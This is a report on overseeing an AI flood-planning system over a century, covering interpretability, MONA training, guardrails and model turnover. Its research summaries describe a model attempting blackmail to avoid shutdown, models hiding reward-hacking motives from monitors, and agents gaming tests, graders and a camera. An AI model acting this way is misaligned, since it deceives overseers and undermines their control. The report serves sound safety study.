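Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels, each with a short and a long path. They edited the activations so that the agent would represent the short path as one it would never take and the start of the long path as its next step. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar strength had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. In another 200 levels, editing the activations that represent a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

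Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler kind of plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and chose different words earlier in the line.

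They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and across all the prompts they tried, their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter.

*What's the plan?* found similar planning circuits in other models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* used a stricter test, in which the same internal pattern had to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

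### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the network's internal state at that layer, and h_final is its state at the last layer, for the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h changes h_final, and E is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by J and passing the result through the model's output step gives a ranked list of words.

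When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on the smallest of three Claude models and 70% on the other two.

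The method also worked on a planned rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

The most relevant experiment for the commissioner may be one that used the method to study a safety test. In the test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the list already included words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the patterns for words suggesting that the situation was artificial.

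The model still refused in the great majority of the edited runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour. The delta commission could use the same method during a rehearsed emergency. If "simulation" appears on the list while the planner is choosing its response, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real flood.

### From a line of verse to a century

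These methods read plans that cover a line of poetry, a short puzzle or the next few actions. They may help the commissioner see what the planner is trying to do now. For example, auditors could look for words about deception while the planner explains why it chose certain pumping sites.

A century-long plan would not fit in what Gurnee and colleagues can read in a model at one moment. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present there at a time. A planner that works on the delta for years would have to keep most of the details in its notes, where the commission can read them. A general aim, such as winning approval, would not have to be in the notes, because training can build it into the network.

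The Sokoban method also has a limitation, which is that it needs many completed examples. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games, using what the agent later did in each game as the correct answers. There are not 3,000 completed delta projects to train on. Engineers could train probes on simulated centuries or on the planner's daily decisions, but they would have to assume that the patterns the probes learned meant the same thing in a real plan for year 60.

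The planner may not have decided yet what it will do in year 60. If the sea rises faster than expected, the planner will make choices that don't exist anywhere in its network today. An audit in year 1 can at best find tendencies that make some choices more likely, and it can't reveal the choices of a different model that replaces the planner in year 25.

Readings that show no misbehaviour can also be falsely reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues found that models do some tasks without using the patterns their method reads. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in those patterns changed which language a model said a passage was in, but the model went on writing fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might likewise not show up in the readings. A planner that has favoured visible works in thousands of training exercises might do so automatically, without the preference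 appearing in the readings.

### What training against a monitor teaches

Developers who can see signs of bad intentions in a model will be tempted to train those intentions away. But the model can satisfy this training either by giving up the intentions or by hiding them, and both earn the same reward if the penalty depends on what the monitor detects.

There is some evidence that models learn to hide their motives. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit an automated grader's biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly rewarded it. Training also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, and it learned to conceal its motive when asked while still exploiting them. In OpenAI experiments that Korbak and colleagues cite, Bowen Baker and others penalised a model when its reasoning trace revealed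 an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without revealing the intention.

The grader-pleasing model's motive was still visible in its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues found a pattern representing the grader's biases in all 100 short conversations they checked. Gurnee and colleagues later found the words "reward" and "bias" in readings of the same model's internal activity, even when the conversation had nothing to do with either. These patterns may have survived because training penalised what the model said but not the patterns themselves.

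Developers can therefore try to protect a monitor by keeping it out of training. They reward the model only for its results, and use the trace and the internal readings only to look for problems. This separation is hard to maintain. Korbak and colleagues note that training a model to give pleasant answers can also change its traces, because the same network writes both. If the people rating the answers can see the traces, the traces may also affect their ratings. Publishing the planner's traces for the whole delta to read could have a similar effect, because the planner's developer would be under pressure to make them look respectable.

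Even a monitor that never affects the score can lose its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a planner with bad aims, the monitor misses one in ten of those, and every planner with good aims passes. Then 47% of the planners that pass will have bad aims. Developers who detect a bad planner need to find and fix what caused the problem in training, because if they simply retrain, the monitor may miss the next bad planner.

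Keeping every internal reading out of training might also rule out useful ways to make models safer. Gurnee and colleagues trained a small Claude model to write about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its internal readings. When the researchers removed the patterns corresponding to those words, the score rose back to 0.22, so the patterns were affecting its behaviour.

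If the commissioner found "honest" in the readings of a planner trained this way, she would know that the training had put the word there. She would still need a test like the one Gurnee and colleagues ran to learn whether the word affected the planner's decisions. She could ask an independent auditor to run that test with a method that the developer had never used in training.

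## Can an agent be trained to make only plans its overseers understand?

An audit can find bad aims only after training has put them into the planner. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose changing the training so that a planner has no reason to learn strategies its overseers can't follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, but never for what actually happens later.

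The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score from a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The delta planner that put its pumps beside the monitoring wells is an example. It gets no reward on the day it installs the pumps, but the good readings depend on them.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, but this fails if nobody can tell that the agent's strategy is bad. MONA is meant to work even in that case.

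### Where the planner gets its foresight

At each step t, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

If an action today leads to a large reward 20 steps later, training strengthens that action whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a term for approval:

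r_t + A_t

Here A_t is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of an action's future usefulness, made before anyone has seen the action's results. The planner can still learn to prepare for the distant future, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. A soil survey in year 1 doesn't keep any land dry, so a planner trained on immediate reward alone would skip it. Engineers know that reliable flood barriers depend on a survey, so they would approve it, and MONA would teach the planner to propose one.

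The table gives made-up scores for three ways to begin the recharge. None has any immediate reward. In the third, the planner has discovered something the engineers don't know about the clay above one layer of sand.

| First step | Later score on the commission's wells | True benefit | Engineers' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the pumps across the delta | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Put most pumps beside the wells | 12 | 1 | 2 |
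| Recharge only one layer of sand | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Ordinary training favours putting the pumps beside the wells, which is worth 1 point to the delta. The engineers will give that step a low score if they see no good reason for it, even if they don't suspect a trick. MONA therefore favours spreading the pumps, which is worth 6 points. It also passes over the best step, because the engineers can't see why that step would work.

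If the planner couldn't game the well measurements, it would find the sand layer under ordinary training, and the delta would do 4 points worse under MONA. On these numbers, the commission should prefer MONA unless it is more than about 56% sure that its measurements can't be gamed.

The planner could recover some of the loss by explaining its discovery, or by proposing a two-year trial in one field, which engineers could see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this gives the agent more opportunity to mislead. A commenter on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA* suggests instead that raters mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and favour several smaller steps that make sense.

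### What each agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between MONA and ordinary training as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Under Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent acting at step t has a control incentive over the immediate reward r_t, the approval A_t and the state s_t that its action directly affects, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step t to the end of the task.

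The proof uses a diagram of cause and effect. In ordinary training, today's action affects tomorrow's state, which affects tomorrow's reward, and that reward counts towards the score for today's action. MONA leaves tomorrow's reward out of that score, so the diagram has no path from today's action through tomorrow's state to the action's score.

In year 1, ordinary training could therefore give the delta planner a reason to weaken the surveyors' office that will check its work in year 60. MONA would not give it that reason, but the planner would still have a reason to influence the engineers scoring today's proposal, because A_t is among the things it still has an incentive to control.

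MONA may make little difference if training tasks are short, because an ordinary planner trained on day-long tasks also gets no reward for results in year 10. MONA matters most if a developer trains the planner on simulated centuries, which would be an obvious way to make it good at plans like the one for the delta.

The theorem covers what training rewards, but a trained network may do something else. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might acquire a "character" that pursues long-range tricks even though training doesn't reward them.

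### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first two, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. A second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not asked whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

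After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's measured score was lower, but its code did better on good tests the researchers kept back. The researchers ran each method ten times.

Both agents had received the same ratings for each step, so rating the steps was not enough to prevent the hacking. Ordinary training still rewarded the first step for making the second easier.

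In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the method didn't also teach the model to write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the rating model probably slightly favored thorough tests, though its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. If he is right, part of MONA's success came from that preference, but the team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone.

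The loan task tested whether the model would covertly use a forbidden attribute. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

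The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The third setting was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Each box was worth a point, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in, and then pushing in the first. For the approval, the researchers used the expected future score of an expert program that always pushed in only one box. Blocking the camera did not help that program, so the agent earned no approval for doing it.

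In data the researchers released from a neural network version of the game, ordinary training produced the camera trick 91.5% of the time. MONA never produced it and led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned the trick when training began, which suggests that it can remove a bad strategy as well as keep an agent from finding one.

### How wrong can the approval be?

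Nobody can give the delta planner perfect approval, so the researchers added random errors to the approval scores in the grid game. When approval was very noisy, an agent that optimised only one step at a time did worse. Letting it optimise over several steps compensated for this, and Lindner told Filan that roughly 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour even with noise. Over longer horizons, the agent began to block the camera.

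How far ahead the agent can safely plan depends on how many steps the trick takes. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. But the commission can't measure the length of a trick that nobody has discovered, so it would have to choose a short horizon and accept a weaker planner.

Looking further ahead doesn't always improve a plan, either. Suppose one path gives 1, −10 and 100 points over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path, which is the better one, with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second, which totals −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always makes an agent safer or that a longer one always makes it more capable.

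Random errors by the engineers are also fairly harmless, because they will rarely reward the first step of a trick. Filan pointed out that human errors are more structured than that, and Lindner agreed that a consistent bias could be worse. In the delta, engineers who always overrate visible works would teach the planner to build too many barriers, however short its horizon.

Approval that depends on results is more dangerous. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the score for the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to make hidden use of nationality, because anything that raised the final score now earned approval, which no longer reflected an opinion about the summary.

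Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table applies them to the delta.

| What the approval depends on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help if the engineers had to finish the plan themselves | The planner can use few ideas that are beyond them |
| Whether the engineers expect the step to help the planner | They reject good steps they can't follow |
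| A forecast from a prediction market or research team | The forecasters foresee a high score but don't reveal that it comes from a trick |
| The result when the engineers finish the plan in a simulator | The planner leads them into completing a trick without noticing |
| The result when the planner finishes the plan in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The real result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

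The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases. The third shows that a better forecaster is not necessarily a better source of approval. If the commission asks a forecasting system whether the wells will show less sinking in year 10, the correct answer for the pumps beside the wells is yes, even if they do little for the delta. The commission would have to ask whether the step will help the delta, and require a reason that its engineers can check.

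### Tricks that fit into a single step

MONA does not prevent an agent from misleading its overseers within one step. In the programming task, the agents sometimes wrote code that only listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such tricks are easier to detect and correct than ones spread over many steps, because a single step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive.

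This limitation is serious for a long-horizon plan, because a planner that hands over the whole delta scheme in one document has taken only a single step, even though the scheme covers a century. Lindner told Filan that ordinary training on human ratings is already "basically" MONA, since it usually optimises one response at a time. Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made people accept more wrong answers, so the commission can expect the same problem with a planner trained to write impressive plans.

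Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as people can evaluate accurately, but small enough that it can't do unacceptable harm. The delta planner could ask for a soil survey, then a design for one barrier, then permission to build it. Resettlement is harder to divide because, even if the commission began by moving ten households, at some point it would have to abandon the village.

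### When the overseer sees only half the plan

The method's safety also depends on what the overseers can foresee. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that people can be fooled by the futures they imagine. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realising that the book would be propaganda for AI. The AI has then earned approval for the first step of a long-range trick, even though training rewarded only that step.

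Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The agent would have to find by chance a first step that people liked for the wrong reason, since nothing in training would lead the agent to it. He expected most preparations for a trick to look odd to a person and to score lower than a sensible alternative.

Filan replied that the danger comes from overseers who foresee a step's good result but not the bad means of achieving it. Overseers who don't foresee the result won't approve the step, and those who foresee both the result and the means will reject it. Overseers could easily miss the means when an agent hands work to somebody else.

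Suppose the delta planner proposes a maintenance company that earns a fee for every centimetre of sinking avoided at the wells. The engineers correctly predict that the readings will improve, and they approve the plan without foreseeing that the company will move the pumps beside the wells to earn more. Lindner described this kind of approval as letting the outcome in early, and said he had no general way to prevent it.

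A commissioner could reduce the risk by asking how each step will improve the numbers before she approves it. If the answer is that the company will find a way, she would withhold approval even if she expects good numbers, though this rule would also block many honest contracts.

### What others have found since

There was little independent evidence by 2026. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reran the simplest version of the grid game and checked the neural network results against DeepMind's released data, but did not repeat those training runs in full. He then replaced the perfect approval with approval from small models that had learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating.

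In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The lack of blocking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring the cheating back.

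DeepMind's researchers also reported a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. Lindner told Filan that he most wanted a test in which developers were really trying to build the best agent for a job.

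The delta plan differs from these experiments most in length. The language models took two steps, and the longest grid games took 50. Every expert judgement in the grid game also came from a program with an exact method for finishing the task, and no engineer has one for handling a century of sea-level rise.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

MONA developed from Paul Christiano's older idea of approval-direction. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that always picks the action its human operator would rate highest after reflection. Christiano contrasted this with giving an agent a goal and letting it find the best means. To set a goal safely, designers have to say which futures are good, whereas an approval-directed agent only needs someone to say which action is good now.

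The two designs rely on different judgements by the overseer. The engineers might need years of study to reach their judgement "after reflection". If that study would convince them that the sand layer was the right choice, an ideal approval-directed planner would choose it today. A MONA planner would not, because it is trained on the scores that real engineers give with the knowledge they have.

But nobody can reward a planner for what engineers would conclude after years of study that never took place. The planner, or a model trained to imitate the engineers, would have to predict their conclusion, and the commission would have no finished study to check the prediction against. MONA gives up some good plans so that the planner is trained on scores someone has actually given.

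MONA also keeps an immediate reward, which a purely approval-directed agent doesn't have. The delta planner could earn r_t for a pump that starts working today and A_t for the survey that will matter in year 15. With good enough approval, this combination can improve on the person who supplies it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the score an expert could expect to collect after each action, then in every state s

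V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

where V is the total expected score. The planner picks the action that would work best if the expert took over afterwards, and this can't be worse than the action the expert would have picked. The guarantee covers the measured score, so it doesn't help if the measure itself is wrong.

### A predictor that doesn't plan

Yoshua Bengio, who has also argued for forbidding long-term planning agents, has proposed separating prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are. The paper sets out a research programme and does not report a finished system. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop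 the idea.

One proposed use is as a guardrail on an agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if

P(harm | action, evidence) > τ

where τ is the highest risk that people will accept. Suppose the delta commission sets τ at 2% and the planner wants to recharge the layer of sand. The predictor gives a 95% probability to a theory on which the chance of serious damage is 0.5%, and a 5% probability to a theory on which it is 60%. The average is about 3.5%, so the guardrail blocks the work until somebody has tested the second theory.

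An average can understate a danger if the predictor gives the correct theory too little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues therefore studied guardrails that search for plausible but pessimistic theories. Such a guardrail would give much more weight to the 60%, but it would also block more harmless actions.

The commission could combine MONA, which changes what a planner learns, with a guardrail that checks the plans it proposes. If the predictor understood the clay better than the engineers did, it might approve the sand layer when they could not. They would then be relying on a forecast they couldn't check, so they would need to know that the predictor was honest and had no aims of its own. That raises many of the same questions they were asking about the planner.

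Like other monitors, the guardrail would also have to be kept out of the planner's training, or the planner might learn to make dangerous plans that the predictor misjudges.

The limits on long-range forecasts also apply to the predictor. If it reports its wide uncertainty about year 60, a strict guardrail will block nearly every irreversible step, and a lenient one will offer little protection. The commission would also need an estimate of the chance of harm without the scheme, since the sea is rising.

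### Would developers accept weaker planners?

Overseers who insist on understandable plans may get worse plans than those who don't. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's move 37, because the move's value surprised human experts. Christiano gives the example of an AI that designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse such designs and give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. If one developer insists on understandable plans, another that trains on results may sell a stronger product.

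Farquhar and colleagues concede that ordinary training will almost always achieve a higher measured score, but they reply that the score may be wrong. In the programming task, the agent with the lower score wrote the better code. A developer who trains on flawed measurements gets a planner that is better at satisfying those measurements, and customers will eventually notice if the code doesn't work. In the delta, however, it could take until year 70 for anyone to notice that a plan has failed. Until then, the neighbour with pumps beside its wells will have the better readings, and its planner will probably win more contracts.

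The objection is also weaker for century-long plans because a rival can't train on their real results either. It can train only on simulations, early measurements or shorter projects, and each of these can reward tricks or teach the wrong lesson. The rival's advantage would be in general skill. A planner trained on the results of thousands of week-long engineering jobs might well design better barriers, and MONA's developers would have to match that skill by training on approval.

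Lindner thinks agents limited to plans their overseers understand could still achieve a lot. He told Filan that he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of, so an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. A group of experts with AI assistants could approve still more good plans. Filan suggested testing this with Go, by training a program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur. The experiment would measure how much performance an agent loses when its plans must be understandable, at least in a game with clear rules.

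Expense is another obstacle. Lindner expected collecting approval to cost more than the method saves in computing, though he had also seen MONA agents find good first steps more easily. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking. A developer could therefore accept the whole argument and still postpone using MONA until its own systems were too capable for such correction to work.

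Farquhar, Lindner and Shah hope that a coalition will support AI designs that are good enough instead of as powerful as possible, which they call "a hope and a gamble". A government that buys a planner can make the training method a condition of the contract instead of relying on that hope, and it can set different conditions for different jobs. The delta's pump software shows its results within weeks, and surveyors can check them at places the planner didn't choose, so the commission could accept a system trained on outcomes there. For resettlement, where no one can wait for the result or reverse it, the commission could insist on a planner trained to propose only steps its engineers could explain to the people who have to move.

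## How can a plan still be checked when those who approved it are gone?

The engineers who explain a resettlement to the villagers will retire decades before anyone knows whether it was wise. The AI model that proposed it will probably be replaced much sooner, since developers now replace models faster than governments replace commissioners.

### How long a model lasts

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI gave retirement dates for several models that had recently been among the companies' best.

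| Model | Date of version | Retirement date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

If each model lasts 18 months, a century would take about 67 models, with six or seven in each commissioner's term. The commission would get little warning of each change. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for most of its main models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster.

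The commission could try to keep its first planner. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange access after a shutdown. But Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commission that paid to keep the same model for a century would also go without every improvement made since year 1.

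The commission will therefore probably replace the planner many times. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and the new model and compare the results, and the commission could do this with 1,000 past decisions. As with the maintenance budget, though, comparing each planner only with the one before could hide a slow change. Suppose each new planner makes the same choice as its predecessor in 98% of cases, and no later planner returns to the first one's choice once it has changed. The last planner of the century would then agree with the first in only about 26% of cases. Comparing each planner's choices with the first one's recorded choices would reveal the change, though engineers would still have to determine which differences were mistakes and which were corrections.

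Laws may not require such a comparison. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after people start using it. That assumption is weak for an agent that adapts as it works, and even weaker for a scheme that replaces its agents every 18 months.

### Could an AI's goals outlast its overseers?

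Replacing an AI model doesn't have to change the goals being pursued. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Human institutions change course partly because their leaders die and their successors have different views. An AI system doesn't have to age, and its owners can keep exact copies of it in many places.

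Keeping several copies of the stored goals protects them from damage. If a file has a 1% chance of corruption each year, a single copy has a 63% chance of corruption over a century. If engineers instead keep three copies, compare them every year and repair any that differs from the majority, the chance that most of the copies fail in the same year at some point in the century is about 3%. With five copies, it is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which would not be true if they were all in one building that could flood.

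An exact copy of a planner can still drift once it starts work. Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning about the world might shift its goals, especially if they are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they seem to be in people. They suggest starting several unchanged copies for important decisions and giving each the evidence in a different order. If the copies reach different conclusions, the order is affecting a judgement that should depend only on the evidence. An unchanged copy can also question the experienced system and check whether it has broken a rule that the copy would never want broken.

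In year 40, the delta commission could run the year-1 version of the planner and ask it whether the latest proposal fits the approved scheme. That version would have no information about what had happened since, so it would need a briefing. If the current planner wrote the briefing, it could leave out facts that would lead the earlier version to reject the proposal, so the commission's staff should write several versions of the briefing themselves.

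Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals than about preventing drift, because they can't identify and rule out every cause of drift. They also assume that developers will first learn to give AI systems the intended goals, which they think nobody yet knows how to do. They argue about what institutions could build, not what institutions are likely to build.

Stability also makes an early mistake more harmful. If the first planner learned in training to win approval, faithful copying would preserve that aim for a century. Finnveden and colleagues warn that institutions with badly chosen and inflexible values could threaten humanity's future.

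### Judging plans for nuclear waste

Governments have already had to judge plans for nuclear waste that outlast everyone involved. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose to people near a planned repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. According to EPA, a court rejected the 10,000-year period in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had recommended a standard that covered the time of greatest risk. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2008), added a limit of 100 millirem a year for the period between 10,000 and one million years.

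The Department of Energy had to show that its design would meet these limits. Environmental Protection's *Yucca Mountain Standards Cover Longer Term Exposure* (2008) reports that the department had to consider climate change, earthquakes, volcanoes and corrosion of the waste packages over the full million years.

The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* notes that the Academy's study found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead. EPA therefore told the department to assume that people near the site would live much as the residents of a nearby town did at the time. The delta commission could treat the upstream province similarly by testing every plan on the assumption that the province takes all the water a treaty allows. This would make rival plans easier to compare, but the commission still would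 not know whether the province will keep to the treaty.

Politics stopped the Yucca Mountain project within a few years. Nevada opposed it, and the federal government cut off its funding. In 2015, after the funding had ended, the nuclear regulator's staff concluded that the design met nearly all the requirements.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico opened in 1999 and holds waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. Its operators had to assess how safe it would be over the next 10,000 years, and the EPA reviews its compliance every five years. The assessment may not assume that anyone will guard the site more than 100 years after it closes. It must include the chance that someone will drill into the waste, estimated from the past century of drilling in the region. Oil companies have since drilled many more wells nearby, so the estimate has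 risen.

On 14 February 2014, a waste drum burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which had been operating for almost 15 years. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. A small amount of plutonium and americium escaped through the ventilation system, about 20 workers received low doses of radiation, and the plant accepted no more waste for disposal until 2017.

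The 10,000-year assessment should not be blamed for this, because it covers the repository after it closes, and separate safety studies covered the years of operation. But the case shows how a plan can fail early because of an ordinary change at another site while its reviewers concentrate on the distant future. The delta's commissioners should ask who supplies the cement as well as how high the sea will be in year 90.

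On 22 October 2026, Finland's government licensed the company Posiva to operate Onkalo, a repository for used reactor fuel on the island of Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) calls the licence the first of its kind in the world. Posiva will seal the fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay that swells when wet, and leave them in the bedrock about 430 metres down. The design is meant to isolate the fuel for more than 100,000 years, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*.

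The Finnish authorities have divided their approval into stages. Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) reports that Posiva can't bury any fuel until STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, confirms in a separate decision that the facility is ready. In August, the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026) quoted Posiva's chief executive as aiming to be ready by the end of 2026. Posiva must also submit a new safety assessment every ten years. Officials who are not yet born may have to decide whether to let Posiva finish, since OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports that the licence ends in 2070 and that Posiva expects to work there until the 2120s.

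World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK began its review in May 2022 and that the ministry had asked for an answer by the end of 2023. STUK gave its answer in August 2026, more than two and a half years late. Posiva kept changing technical details, and STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* explains that the company had to describe even the smallest changes so that the regulator could assess their long-term effects. In January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *STUK on track to issue statement on Finnish repository this year*, STUK also saw signs that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to proceed before it had fully considered the requirements. A delta commission would need a reviewer that can miss a political deadline by years without being replaced.

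Onkalo is easier to hand down than the delta scheme in that the repository is supposed to stay safe with nobody looking after it once Posiva has filled and sealed the tunnels. The fuel also becomes less radioactive every year. The delta's pumps, by contrast, will need power, spare parts and competent staff for as long as people live there, while the sea keeps rising.

### What the right to stop is worth

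If the commission can stop the scheme when it goes wrong, it doesn't need to be as sure about it in year 1. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to developing unspoilt land. Someone who leaves a valley alone can still build there next year, but building can't be undone. If better information is likely to arrive, the average return on building overstates the case for going ahead now, because it leaves out the value of being able to choose later. This is true even for people who don't mind risk.

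Suppose the delta scheme has a 60% chance of gaining 300 points and a 40% chance of losing 250. Committing to it fully gains 80 points on average (0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 250). The planner also offers a version that the commission can stop. The option to stop takes 30 points off the result, so this version gains 270 if it works and loses 280 if it fails and nobody stops it. If the commission stops it, the total loss is 50.

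Let q be the chance that overseers recognise a failing scheme in time, and assume for now that they never stop a good one. The stoppable version is worth

V(q) = 0.6 × 270 − 0.4 × [50q + 280(1 − q)] = 50 + 92q

| Version of the scheme | Average value |
|---|---|
| Full commitment | 80 |
| Stoppable, overseers always recognise failure | 142 |
| Stoppable, they recognise it 70% of the time | 114 |
| Stoppable, they recognise it 30% of the time | 78 |
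| Stoppable, they never recognise it | 50 |

The stoppable version is better only if q is above about 33%. The commission that signs the scheme may have excellent engineers and expect a q of 70%. If its successors lose the skill to judge the planner's work, q could fall to 30%, and the extra 30 points would not have been worth it. The cost of being able to stop therefore includes paying for independent engineers in year 50.

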